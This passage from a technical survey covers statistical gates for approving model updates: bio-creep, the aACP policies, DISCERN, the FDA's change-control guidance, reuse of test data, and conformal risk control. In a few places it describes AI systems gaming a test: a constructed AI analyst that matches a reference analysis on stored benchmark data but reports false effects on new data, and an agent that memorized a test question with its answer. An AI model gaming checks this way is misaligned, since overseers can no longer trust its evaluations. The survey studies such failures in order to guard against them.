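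m_k(g) ≥ m_k(f) − ε_k for every k, and m_k(g) > m_k(f) for at least one k.

The candidate must therefore improve something and must not lose too much on anything else. With a single measure, this rules out any decline. With two, a series of acceptable updates can make both worse:

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% |
| First update | 77.5% | 81.25% |
| Second update | 78.75% | 78.75% |

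With a tolerance of 5 points, each update is acceptable compared with the version just before it. But the second update is worse than the original on both measures, so it would not be an acceptable replacement for it.

### Which earlier versions to compare with

Feng and colleagues compare several automatic approval policies, which they call aACPs (automatic algorithmic change protocols). aACP-Reset tests each candidate against the latest approved version at the 5% level, so it allows the decline in the table. aACP-Baseline tests against the original version instead. This limits the total loss, but once the software has improved, the policy still lets it fall to slightly below the original's level.

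Their other two policies require a candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. If every approval meets this standard, no measure can fall more than its tolerance below the best value that any approved version has had. The policies make the comparisons in order, from the oldest version to the newest, and stop at the first failure. Like a gate that requires every slice to pass, they don't have to divide the significance level among the comparisons.

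A bad approval is the approval of a version that is not an acceptable replacement for at least one previously approved version. The Bad Approval Count at step T is an expected number over a window of W steps:

BAC_W(T) = E[number of bad approvals from step T − W to step T].

The probability of any bad approval in the window cannot exceed this number. aACP-BAC keeps the number at or below a limit α by requiring the levels of the tests that count toward the window to add up to at most α. As tests leave the window, their share of the budget becomes available again. An infinite window would give a lifetime guarantee, but Feng and colleagues consider that too strict in most cases because used budget would never become available again.

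The Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios are for manufacturers who can accept occasional declines if the software improves on average. A benchmark is an approved version that has also passed a test for being better than the previous benchmark, with every tolerance set to zero. A bad benchmark is one that is not actually better. Within the window, the two ratios are

bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks) and bad benchmarks / (1 + new benchmarks).

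aACP-BABR limits modified versions of these, dividing the expected numerator by the expected denominator. Each new benchmark also adds to the budget for further tests. Dividing by the number of approvals would be easy to exploit, since a manufacturer could alternate between two versions that are acceptable replacements for each other and collect as many approvals as it liked.

### What the simulations found

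Feng and colleagues simulated diagnostic software with a tolerance of 5 points on both sensitivity and specificity. aACP-BAC and aACP-BABR had a limit of 0.2 and a window of 15 steps, and each scenario had 50 runs:

- **Gradual decline** (200 steps): each candidate was 2.5 points worse than the incumbent on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures taking turns.
- **Rise and fall** (100 steps): candidates improved for 15 steps, then alternately declined and improved for ten steps at a time.
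- **More training data** (40 steps): the manufacturer retrained the same kind of model on a growing data set.
- **Large gains** (20 steps): each candidate was 4 points better than the incumbent on both measures.

The table gives sensitivity in per cent. Specificity followed much the same pattern.

| Policy | Gradual decline, at the end | Rise and fall, at the end | More training data, average over time | Large gains, average over time |
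|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |
| Approve everything | not reported | 71.1 | 92.2 | 79.0 |
| aACP-Baseline | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 77.9 |
| aACP-Reset | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| aACP-BAC | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.3 |
| aACP-BABR | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

When performance declined gradually, aACP-Reset approved about nine updates and lost roughly 7 points on each measure. aACP-Baseline prevented this loss but made up to 6.3 bad approvals in a window when candidates' performance rose and fell. aACP-BAC and aACP-BABR made no bad approvals in either scenario. The simulations support comparing candidates with all approved versions, since each simpler policy failed in one scenario.

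The extra protection delayed improvements. When gains were large, average sensitivity was about 1.5 to 2 points lower than under aACP-Reset, although all the policies that accepted updates ended at about 80%. With more training data, average sensitivity was nearly 10 points lower than under a policy that approved everything. These results also assume that the patient population doesn't change.

### What each remedy costs

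The simplest remedy is to set the tolerance to zero, so that every approved update has to be an improvement. This blocks most changes made for cost, speed or simplicity, because a cheaper model that performs exactly as well as the current one has at most a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, however much data the team collects.

A team could instead give the kth approved update a tolerance of ε_k, chosen so that the tolerances have a finite sum. If it accepts a total loss of 2 points, it could allow 2/[k(k + 1)] points for the kth update. The next table compares this with other rules for a candidate exactly as good as both the incumbent and the original. In this example, the candidate disagrees with the incumbent on 5% of cases, and the twentieth candidate disagrees with the original on 20%. Each figure is the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of passing a one-sided fixed-sample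 test at the 5% level.

| Rule | Most that 20 correct approvals can lose | Cases for the 1st update | Cases for the 20th update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point every time | 20 points | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| 0.1 points every time | 2 points | 309,000 | 309,000 |
| 2/[k(k + 1)] points for the kth update | 1.9 points | 3,100 | 136 million |
| Second test, at most 2 points worse than the original | 2 points | 770 | 3,100 |

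Shrinking the tolerance ε adds far more cases than shrinking the error probability α, because the number of cases needed grows with the square of 1/ε but only with the logarithm of 1/α. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number. The exception is an update that changes almost nothing, because the disagreement rate limits how much it can lose. The tenth tolerance in the schedule is 0.018 points, and about 20,000 unlabelled requests in a row without a disagreement would show, at the 2.5% level, that such an update stays within it.

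A second test against a fixed past version, or anchor, needs much less data because it measures the total loss directly. Both tests can use the same cases if the team runs all three versions on them. But the team must keep the anchor running, which may be impossible if an outside supplier withdraws the model. Approvals also become harder as the permitted loss runs out. If the incumbent is 1.5 points worse than the anchor, a candidate as good as the incumbent has only half a point to spare and needs about 49,000 cases at a 20% disagreement rate.

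An old anchor also gives little protection after large improvements, as aACP-Baseline's results show. The team can replace it with a newer version once a test shows that version is better, much as aACP-BABR does with its benchmarks. Each replacement needs a share of the error budget, because mistakenly adopting a worse anchor would permit further decline.

If all the planned versions, such as five levels of compression, are available at the start, the team can compare them with the original in a single experiment. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* uses this approach to find how far doctors can shorten a treatment, and it avoids bio-creep because the control never changes.

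If old versions no longer run, the team can keep a budget for total loss. After each approval, it adds the upper confidence limit for Δ to a running total, and it rejects any candidate that would take the total above 2 points. A proven improvement has a negative upper limit and so restores some of the budget. But uncertainty uses up the budget even when nothing gets worse. With 3,100 cases and 5% disagreement, a harmless update has an upper limit of about 0.66 points on average, so three such updates use nearly the whole budget.

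Another kind of budget limits the system's average risk over time. In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) lets the software decline to make a prediction for a fixed penalty, and keeps its average risk from exceeding that penalty plus a margin. This method can also handle limited changes in the population, but it only makes sense where someone else can take over the cases the software declines.

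For most services, an anchor that moves up after proven improvements looks like the best choice. But no automatic rule is likely to be enough indefinitely. Feng and colleagues found that their policies could not control errors forever without giving up much of the benefit of updates, and they suggested that human experts do a full review every few years.

### Does DISCERN rule out bio-creep?

DISCERN's error budget limits the probability that any audit in the series issues a false verdict. But a certificate is only a claim that Δ is below ε. If ε is 1 point, twenty updates that each lose 0.4 points can all receive correct certificates and leave the system 8 points worse. Balachandran writes that the budget "already rules out bio-creep in the family-wise sense", but it doesn't prevent this loss, because none of the verdicts is false.

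Such losses occurred in Balachandran's experiments. Some of the correctly certified updates had true losses between 0.5 and 1 point. Retraining a classifier after corrupting 30% of its labels typically caused a loss of 0.84 points, which is also within the tolerance.

DISCERN's alarm gives partial protection, because it goes off when the evidence shows any loss. If the loss Δ is above half the tolerance ε, the lower end of the confidence interval will usually rise above zero before the upper end falls below ε, so the alarm will tend to come before the certificate. An update with a loss below half the tolerance will usually be certified first. Twenty updates could therefore add up to a loss of nearly 10 points without any unusual luck.

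Preventing these permitted losses requires one of the remedies above. DISCERN's guarantee holds for any pair of versions and any tolerance in each audit, so a team could also audit every candidate against an anchor, as long as the same error budget covers the extra audits.

### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers get approval in advance for a series of changes to medical devices that use AI. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a manufacturer's plan describe the changes, their likely impact, and the methods for developing and testing them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer does not need to make a new submission for each change in it.

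The December 2024 edition of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations* advises manufacturers to test each modified device against both the original and the last modified version, using criteria set in advance and test data kept separate from development. They should not release a change that fails these criteria unless they can resolve the failure. They should also assess the cumulative impact of all planned changes, and FDA slides on the 2025 edition include the same assessment.

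These recommendations are not legally binding, and manufacturers propose their own acceptance criteria. Comparing each device with both the original and its immediate predecessor would catch the worst failures of aACP-Reset and aACP-Baseline, but it could still miss a slow decline from a peak unless the manufacturer also tests against the best version it has released. For example, a device that has improved from 70% to 80% sensitivity could fall back to 70% through a series of small losses without failing either comparison.

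## Choosing updates on data that has been used before

Every guarantee so far assumes fresh data. Labelled cases are expensive, so many teams test one candidate after another on the same set. Each result then affects which candidates the team tries next, and the scores of the chosen candidates tend to be too high.

Suppose a developer writes 100 candidates. Each answers 80% of requests correctly, and their errors are independent. If the developer scores them all on the same 400 cases, chance gives each score a standard deviation of

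√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 2 percentage points.

The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring candidate will therefore score about 85%, five points above its true accuracy. If the incumbent is also right 80% of the time, a one-sided paired test at the 5% level on these 400 cases will approve that candidate about half the time. On 400 new cases, the same test would approve it at most 5% of the time.

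A larger test set reduces this bias slowly, and halving it takes 1,600 cases. The bias also grows slowly as candidates are added, reaching about 6.5 points with 1,000 candidates.

### The step of the proof that fails

The betting proof requires that p, the candidate's chance of winning the next disagreement, be at most one half given everything that happened earlier, including whatever led the developer to choose this candidate. With fresh cases, this holds for any candidate no better than the incumbent, because earlier events carry no information about the next case.

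In the example, earlier events include the scores on all 400 cases. The winner typically has 68 wins and 48 losses against the incumbent, so a disagreement picked at random from these cases has a 59% chance of being a win. At λ = 0.2, the gambler's wealth then grows by 3% per disagreement on average, even though the candidate is no better than the incumbent. If the developer has kept the individual results, every outcome is already known and p is either 0 or 1. The wealth is no longer a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality does not apply.

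This example has a simple remedy, because the developer wrote all 100 candidates before seeing any results. Each candidate has a valid e-value, so the developer can divide the error probability by 100, which raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000. But if the developer then studies the errors and writes a 101st candidate to fix them, counting it as one more test isn't enough, because with different test cases the developer would have written a different candidate.

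In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish three sources of error. Picking the best of several candidates and testing over many rounds both cause errors even if every round uses fresh data, and ordinary corrections for the number of tests handle them. Adapting later candidates to earlier results causes a further error only when the developer reuses the data.

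### Memorizing the test

The bias has no useful upper limit if whoever proposes the candidates can read the test cases. In their paper on continual validation, Sun and colleagues construct an AI analyst that gives the same answer as a valid reference analysis on every stored data set and reports an effect on all others. New data with continuous measurements almost never match a stored data set exactly, so on new data the analyst is wrong whenever there is no effect. Yet it gets the same benchmark results as the reference analysis. A larger stored set or a stricter significance level would not expose it unless the reference analysis also failed.

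Gao and colleagues observed a milder form of memorization in an agent that answers questions by combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used the same 20 questions to propose and test updates, and kept every update that raised the score. After ten rounds, the average score on these questions was 24.4 points higher than at the start. On separate questions, it was 5.1 points higher than at the start after one round, but 2.2 points lower after ten.

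One of the accepted updates stored a question about a Lady Gaga remix album together with its correct answer. The agent then answered that question correctly when it came up again, but it also retrieved this memory for other questions that contained the word "album", which reduced the number of article paragraphs it could consult. On 100 separate questions, the update lowered the average score from 54.6% to 48.0%. Thirteen answers got worse and none improved.

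### When tests can share data

The proof for SGM adds up the tests' error probabilities (a union bound), so the tests don't have to be independent, but each must be valid for its own candidate. If reusing data raises one test's true error probability from 1% to 50%, that test adds 50% to the union bound.

Balachandran's theorem for a series of DISCERN audits assumes fresh traffic for each one. A remark after the theorem adds that audits may share traffic without losing the lifetime guarantee, because the union bound does not require independence. This is true if the team chose all the pairs of versions before the traffic arrived. For example, the team could audit five compressed copies of a model against the same incumbent on the same requests. It is not true in general if the team retrains the model on disagreements labelled in the first audit and then audits the result on the same requests.

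ZayxShawn defends PACE's reuse of its 40 problems by arguing that an agent needs a test that remains valid however often the agent looks at the same data. With an anytime-valid test, the agent may look at the growing evidence for one candidate as often as it likes, but it may not use that evidence to create the next candidate and then count the same evidence again. The paper partly concedes this by treating the effect of adaptation across rounds as an empirical matter that its theorem does not cover.

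The defence holds until the first approval. In PACE's algorithm, the proposer receives only the current prompt, which is the original prompt until the gate approves an edit. Up to then, the 40 problems have not influenced any candidate, so the 5% test is valid for each one. After an approval, later candidates build on an edit that passed because of those problems. If there has been one approval by round 20, it could have come in any of the 19 earlier rounds. Adding up a 5% error probability for each of them gives a bound of 95%, which is almost useless. PACE rarely approved more than one edit per run in its main experiments, which may be why reuse did little visible harm.

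### Fresh cases and fresh simulations

Using fresh cases solves the problem completely, but the team must keep paying for labels. In the earlier example, where each of 100 candidates wins 60% of disagreements, the lifetime schedule needed about 51,000 disagreements in total.

Continual validation instead freezes each version, then tests it on newly simulated data. Sun and colleagues calculate that the first update needs about 28,000 data sets per scenario if the version's error rate is 4.0% and the limit is 4.52%. Comparing the version with the reference analysis on the same data sets reduces this to about 1,400, if the version never reports an effect where the reference analysis doesn't.

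New data sets are not enough if the scenarios stay the same, because a version can also adapt to the scenarios. The drug analyst's original scenarios had 24, 36 or 48 volunteers. In another experiment, the validator also drew random scenarios after freezing each version, and it rejected twelve updates that raised the error rate at other sample sizes. Four of these updates left the analysis unchanged at the three original sizes, so the original scenarios could not have revealed the problem.

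The method also assumes that real studies follow the simulated distributions and that a version cannot distinguish simulated data from real data. The second assumption can fail when the simulator resamples old studies, because the same volunteer may appear twice. A version that detected such repeats could behave well in simulations but not in real studies.

### Restricting what the proposer learns

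Another approach reuses the test cases but limits how much information about them reaches the proposer. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposed keeping a hidden test set alongside a development set that the analyst can use freely. When the analyst requests a score, the algorithm compares the results on both sets. If they are close, it returns the development score, which reveals very little about the hidden cases. Otherwise it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts from a limited budget. The analyst can request a great many scores as long as few of the requests reveal overfitting, but the answers are less precise and the budget eventually runs out.

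Blum and Hardt (2015) designed *The Ladder* for the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin and otherwise repeats the old score, so competitors learn nothing from small changes that happen to fit the test set. The guaranteed error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of cases. A tenfold reduction therefore takes about 1,000 times as many cases, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average on fresh data.

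The gate in Sun and colleagues' paper on reused benchmarks, called REUSE, reveals only its decisions. The proposer may use separate development data in any way it likes, but it never sees a test score or a failed test case. The test set can then influence a candidate only through the earlier decisions. For any particular history of decisions, the proposer would have produced the same candidates whatever the test cases were, so a test of those candidates is valid. REUSE divides the error budget among all possible histories. If the proposer offers K candidates per round and there have been p approvals before round t, each candidate has an error budget of

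δ / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹],

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds ended in approval.

If each round has one candidate and none has been approved, this budget in round 100 is half of what the fresh-data schedule δ/[k(k + 1)] would allow. After ten approvals there are about 16 trillion possible histories, and a betting gate at the resulting level would need about 2,360 disagreements for a candidate with a 60% win rate, instead of 607. This is nearly four times as many, but the gate can use the same cases in all 100 rounds. Over a long series of updates, careful reuse can therefore require far fewer labels than fresh data.

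The size of the test set still limits which improvements the gate can find. By the formula in the paper, the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect is about

√(2ρ log(2/a) / n),

where ρ is the disagreement rate, n the number of test cases and a the candidate's error budget. With 10,000 cases and 5% disagreement, this is 1.2 points in round 100 if there have been no approvals and 2.2 points if there have been ten. The researchers prove that, for a class of threshold rules, comparable growth is unavoidable if the gate is to withstand a proposer that adapts to its decisions.

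REUSE was tested on an agent that edits a program for classifying forest cover, with up to eight proposals in each of 200 rounds. None of REUSE's approvals were false, compared with up to 20.7% for competing gates, and its final accuracy was within 0.04 points of the best. However, the proposer had 20,000 development examples to learn from. An agent with only 40 labelled problems would have to split them between development and testing, and would probably make little progress.

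### Redrawing from a fixed pool

Wu and colleagues show that a gate can reuse a pool without hiding past results, provided it tests a narrower claim. The gate freezes the candidate, then draws cases from the pool at random with replacement. The proposer cannot predict which cases will be drawn, whatever it has learned about the pool. The outcomes are therefore i.i.d., with a mean equal to the average difference over the whole pool. This satisfies the premise of the betting proof, but the hypothesis is now that the candidate is no better *on this pool*. An agent that has memorized the pool will be approved, correctly, because it is better on those cases.

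The argument holds only if every candidate is tested on new draws and chosen before anyone sees them. If a case is drawn again, the team can use a version's stored answer instead of rerunning that version. If the team can run both versions on the entire pool, it can calculate the difference exactly and doesn't need a statistical test.

In SGM's image-classification experiment, the pool had 49,968 images and each test drew from it 25,000 times. The approved update gained 11.9 points in its test and 12.0 points on 12,804 separate images. There was no sign of overfitting to the pool, but the experiment had only two rounds, so the proposer had little opportunity to adapt.

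### TRUST's assumed limit on the bias

TRUST samples 40 cases per round from a pool of 200 and allows for reuse by requiring stronger evidence. Let ζ be the probability that the next case has appeared in an earlier round. Instead of showing that the candidate's loss is below the tolerance ε, the evidence must show that it is below

ε − 2ζβ,

where β is a number the team chooses. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues set ε to 10 points and β to 0.01. When every case has been used before, the evidence must therefore rule out a loss of 8 points.

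The proof assumes that, whatever happened earlier in the run, a candidate that is truly worse by 10 points or more will still look at least 8 points worse, on average, on the reused cases. After ten rounds, about 89% of the pool has been used, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on this assumption. The 2-point allowance is small compared with the 5-point bias in the example of 100 candidates. In the Wikipedia experiment, the gap between reused and separate questions grew to 27 points over ten rounds, although those conditions were deliberately harsh.

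A larger β makes the assumption safer but blocks more improvements. On one benchmark, raising β from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the average gain from 11.6 points to 2.8. With no correction, the gain was 11.0 points, and 23% of approvals brought no improvement, compared with 10% at β = 0.01. Each setting had only five runs, so these differences are uncertain.

The paper gives no way to find β from data. A team could compare candidates' results on reused and fresh cases, and a large enough gap would show that its β is too small. This comparison cannot confirm that β is large enough, because the assumption also covers candidates that the proposer has not yet made. A better proposer, or one that sees more detailed feedback, could exploit the reused cases more effectively.

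The comparison also needs the fresh data that the correction was meant to save. If two versions disagree on 20% of cases, measuring their difference to within 1 percentage point takes about 7,700 fresh cases, and a team that had them could test the candidate on them directly. TRUST's correction is a sensible precaution, but its guarantee depends on an assumption that the team can't verify. The condition behind REUSE is easier to check, because the team can inspect its own software to see what information reaches the proposer.

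## Conformal risk control and its anytime-valid versions

A developer often has to choose how cautiously a version should act, for example by setting the confidence threshold above which a model answers without a human check. Conformal methods set such thresholds from labelled cases, called calibration data, so that the expected loss stays below a limit. The basic methods assume only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint distribution. Their guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so the expected loss can still exceed the limit for the threshold chosen from a particular set.

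### The rank argument

Suppose a model routes customers' requests to departments and can list several departments when it is unsure. It gives each department a probability, and the department's score is 1 minus that probability, so a high score means a poor match. The developer takes 99 labelled requests that were not used in training and records the correct department's score for each.

A new request brings the total to 100. If the requests are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the score of the new request's correct department is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. The developer sets the threshold at the 90th-smallest calibration score and lists every department whose score is at or below it. The correct department is missing only if its score ranks between 91 and 100, which happens with probability exactly 10%.

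This is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that the guarantee holds no matter how bad the model is. A model with random scores would still list the correct department 90% of the time, but only because it would list about 90% of all departments.

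The 90% is also an average over all kinds of request. If nine in ten requests are in English, a system that always lists the correct department for English requests and never for the others has 90% coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend calibrating each group separately, which requires enough labelled cases from every group.

### From missed answers to expected loss

Some errors are only partial. If a request needs three departments and the model lists two of them, the loss is one third. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to losses of this kind. Let c be the threshold, with higher values more cautious, and let R̂(c) be the average loss on n calibration cases. If B is the largest possible loss and r is the risk limit, the developer chooses the smallest c for which

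[n / (n + 1)] × R̂(c) + B / (n + 1) ≤ r.

With the 0/1 loss, 99 cases and a limit of 10%, this becomes (errors + 1)/100 ≤ 0.10, so the threshold may produce at most nine calibration errors. This matches the rank argument, since nine calibration scores lie above the 90th-smallest. Allowing a tenth error would raise the new case's chance of an error to 11%. With fewer than nine calibration cases, even zero errors doesn't meet the 10% limit, and the developer must use the most cautious setting. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 cases.

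The proof starts with an imagined developer who already knows the new case's loss at every threshold and chooses the smallest c at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most r. This choice does not depend on the order of the cases, and the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss is at most r. A real developer does not know the new loss, so the term B/(n + 1) counts it as B, the largest possible loss. The actual threshold is therefore at least as cautious as the imagined one. If more caution never increases the loss, the expected loss at the actual threshold is also at most r.

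The rule uses nearly all of the permitted risk. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on a model that outlined polyps in images of the gut, where the loss was the share of polyp pixels the model missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data. In a test on photographs of everyday objects, with 4,000 calibration images, the average share of objects missed was 9.96%.

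The proof also treats the model as fixed. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) formally requires the cases to be exchangeable given the model's training data. The guarantee for a threshold calibrated for the incumbent therefore does not extend to a candidate. If the developer trained the candidate on the calibration cases, a threshold set from those cases will probably be too lenient.

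### When caution can increase the loss

The share of listed departments that are wrong can rise as the list gets shorter. If a list contains one right and one wrong department, removing the right one raises this share from 50% to 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a more cautious setting can increase the loss, the rule's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to B, whatever the limit.

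They replace the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but it is very conservative unless the original loss almost always falls as caution increases. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) instead start from the most cautious threshold and relax it only as long as the average calibration loss stays within the limit. Their guarantee requires smooth losses and a stable threshold, one that changes little when a single case is replaced. They used the method to limit the share of false claims in answers to medical questions.

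*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the standard proof has two steps. First, the choice of threshold is stable because the loss never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. Second, this stability controls the risk. Other losses can therefore have the same guarantee if the developer can establish stability in another way.

### How often a single threshold misses its target

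The guarantee averages over the calibration data and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. But a developer usually calibrates once and then applies the same threshold to thousands of requests. Whether that threshold meets the limit depends on which calibration cases were drawn.

If the cases are independent and no scores are tied, the threshold's true coverage follows a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution, where l is (n + 1)r rounded down. With 99 cases and a limit of 10%, this is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 points. About 46% of calibration sets produce a threshold with coverage below 90%, and about 6% produce one with a true error rate above 15%.

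More calibration data makes these misses smaller but not rarer. With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, according to Angelopoulos and Bates. But Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro calculate in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) that 48% of calibration sets of 500 cases still miss the target.

The alternative is a high-probability guarantee for the threshold in hand. If R(c) is the true risk at the chosen threshold, it states that

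P(R(c) ≤ r) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration data. Risk-controlling prediction sets, which statisticians introduced shortly before conformal risk control, provide this for losses that never rise with caution. For the 0/1 loss, the developer can calculate how many errors to allow. If the threshold permits k errors among n independent cases, the chance that its true error rate exceeds r is at most the probability of k or fewer errors at an error rate of exactly r. With 99 cases and a 10% limit, that is 46% for nine errors, 6% for five and 2.5% for four. A developer who wants 90% confidence must therefore allow only five errors instead of nine.

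### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, obtain a high-probability guarantee without requiring the loss to fall with caution. They treat calibration as a set of hypothesis tests:

1. List the possible settings before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each setting, take "the risk is above r" as the null hypothesis and calculate a p-value.
3. Correct for the number of tests, so that the probability of accepting any unsafe setting is at most α.
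4. Deploy any setting that passes.

For losses between 0 and 1, one valid p-value is exp(−2n(r − R̂)²) when the average calibration loss R̂ is below r, and 1 otherwise. The developer may use the same data to choose among the settings that pass, for example to find the one with the shortest lists, because the guarantee covers all of them at once. The guarantee requires calibration cases to be drawn independently from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

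The correction determines how much evidence each setting needs. Suppose a developer tests 20 settings on 1,000 cases, with an error limit of 10% and α = 10%. If the developer splits α equally among the tests, a setting passes an exact binomial test with at most 75 errors. The developer can instead test the settings in an order fixed beforehand, starting with the most promising, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full α, so a setting passes with up to 87 errors. This works well if the developer can guess which settings are most likely to pass, but an early failure rules out every later setting.

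Both versions can be used only once the calibration set is complete. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* also describes an adaptive form of Learn then Test, which uses e-processes to reduce the number of labels needed.

### A threshold for every moment

A team that collects labels continuously will want to update its threshold as they arrive. Recalculating a fixed-size guarantee after each label is another case of repeated looks. For the 0/1 loss, Hultberg and colleagues prove that under mild conditions both the standard conformal rule and a common high-probability version are certain to exceed the risk limit at some sample size, and in fact at infinitely many. An anytime-valid threshold c_t must satisfy

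P(R(c_t) ≤ r for every t) ≥ 1 − α.

Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, achieve this with a separate betting game for each threshold. The null hypothesis in each game is that the risk at that threshold is at least r, and each case multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(r − loss).

With λ = 0.6 and r = 10%, a correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1.06 and an error multiplies it by 0.46. The method starts at the most cautious threshold and moves to a looser one only if the wealth has reached 1/α in the games for that threshold and every threshold along the way.

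As with confidence sequences, only one of the games can cause an error. Let c* be the least cautious threshold that is actually safe. If the risk changes continuously with the threshold, the risk at c* is exactly r, so its null hypothesis is true. To choose an unsafe threshold, the method would have to pass c*, which requires the wealth in the game for c* to reach 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the probability of this is at most α. The argument assumes independent cases from one distribution, bounded losses and a risk that never rises with caution.

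Xu and colleagues also reduce the number of labels by labelling a random selection of cases and weighting them as DISCERN does, but random labelling alone saves almost nothing. At α = 5% and r = 10%, betting the largest permitted stake certifies a threshold after 29 labelled cases without an error. If the developer labels a random 30% of cases, a labelled error can count as more than three errors, so the largest permitted stake is smaller. Certification then takes 99 cases without a recorded error, about 30 of them labelled.

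The method saves labels by concentrating them on cases whose outcome is hard to predict. In the analysis by Xu and colleagues, the best labelling probability is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss given the model's input. A case with an even chance of error should therefore be labelled about five times as often as one with a 1% chance. The method can also subtract the model's own prediction of the loss and use labels only to correct that prediction. Poor predictions slow the growth of wealth but do not invalidate the guarantee.

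They tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with a limit of 10%, α = 5% and labels for 30% of cases. The model listed its most probable categories until their probabilities added up to a threshold, and the smallest safe threshold was about 83%. In runs of 3,000 labels, choosing cases by the model's uncertainty brought the threshold closer to this value than labelling every case or a random 30%. The same was true in 100 simulated runs of 2,500 labels. In both experiments, the share of runs that ever used an unsafe threshold stayed below 5%.

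Hultberg and colleagues replace the betting games with a formula. They choose the smallest c for which R̂(c) ≤ r − γ_n, where γ_n is a safety margin. For losses between 0 and 1 and r of at most one half, the margin is

γ_n = 1.44 √(r(1 − r)h_n / n), with h_n = 2 log(log₂(n/m) + 1) + log(π²/(6α)).

Here m is the smallest sample size at which the margin is no larger than r. Until the sample reaches that size, the method returns only the most cautious setting. With α = 10%, this lasts for the first 52 cases if the limit is 10% and for the first 574 if it is 1%.

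The proof again depends on a single threshold, c*. For the 0/1 loss, c* is the quantile that a share r of the scores exceed. The chosen threshold can be unsafe only if the average calibration loss at c* falls more than γ_n below r. A time-uniform bound like those behind confidence sequences limits the probability that this ever happens. Like the betting method, the proof assumes independent cases and bounded losses that never rise as the threshold becomes more cautious. Hultberg and colleagues also prove that, for the 0/1 loss, no fixed margin that shrinks faster than √(log log n / n) can work.

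The table shows how many calibration errors each method allows with a limit of 10%. The last three columns use α = 10%, and the betting column uses the fixed stake of 0.6 with every case labelled.

| Calibration cases | Average guarantee | 90% probability at this size | 90% at every size, betting | 90% at every size, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 87 | 67 | 66 |
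| 10,000 | 999 | 961 | 695 | 884 |

A fixed stake of 0.6 suits small samples. With large samples, it rejects every threshold with an error rate above about 7%, while the error rate allowed by the formula keeps approaching 10%. Stakes that adapt to earlier results avoid most of this loss. If the team doesn't need a useful threshold early, it can also improve the formula by setting m to 1,000 in advance, which raises the number of errors allowed at 1,000 cases from 66 to 77.

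Hultberg and colleagues ran simulations with a 5% risk limit and α = 10%. Their threshold kept the risk within the limit throughout most runs, while the fixed-size method exceeded it at some point in many runs. On ImageNet, their method needed only slightly more calibration data than the fixed-size method to produce lists of the same average length. They also give a version for new cases whose distribution differs from that of the calibration data, provided the developer knows exactly how the two distributions differ.

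The betting method is probably the better choice for a team with expensive labels, because it works with fewer cases and lets the team select which ones to label. The formula is easier to compute and audit, and it shows in advance how much data a given limit will require.

### What each method bounds

| Method | Subject | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| E-value or e-process | a claim, such as "the error rate is 10%" | the probability of strong evidence against the claim if it is true |
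| Confidence sequence | an unknown quantity, such as the risk difference Δ | the probability that the reported range ever excludes the true value |
| Conformal risk control | a rule with an adjustable threshold | the expected loss on a new case, averaged over calibration sets |
| Learn then Test and risk-controlling prediction sets | a rule with one or more settings | the probability that the chosen setting has a risk above the limit |
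| Anytime-valid risk control | a rule whose threshold changes as labels arrive | the probability that its risk is ever above the limit |

Suppose a threshold produces nine errors in 99 cases. The equal-weight average of likelihood ratios from earlier gives an e-value of 0.08 against an error rate of 10%, so there is no evidence against that rate. The matching 95% confidence sequence gives a range from about 2% to 22%. Conformal risk control still accepts the threshold at a limit of 10%. These results are consistent because the conformal guarantee applies to the rule's performance across many calibration sets, not to whether this particular threshold has an error rate below 10%.

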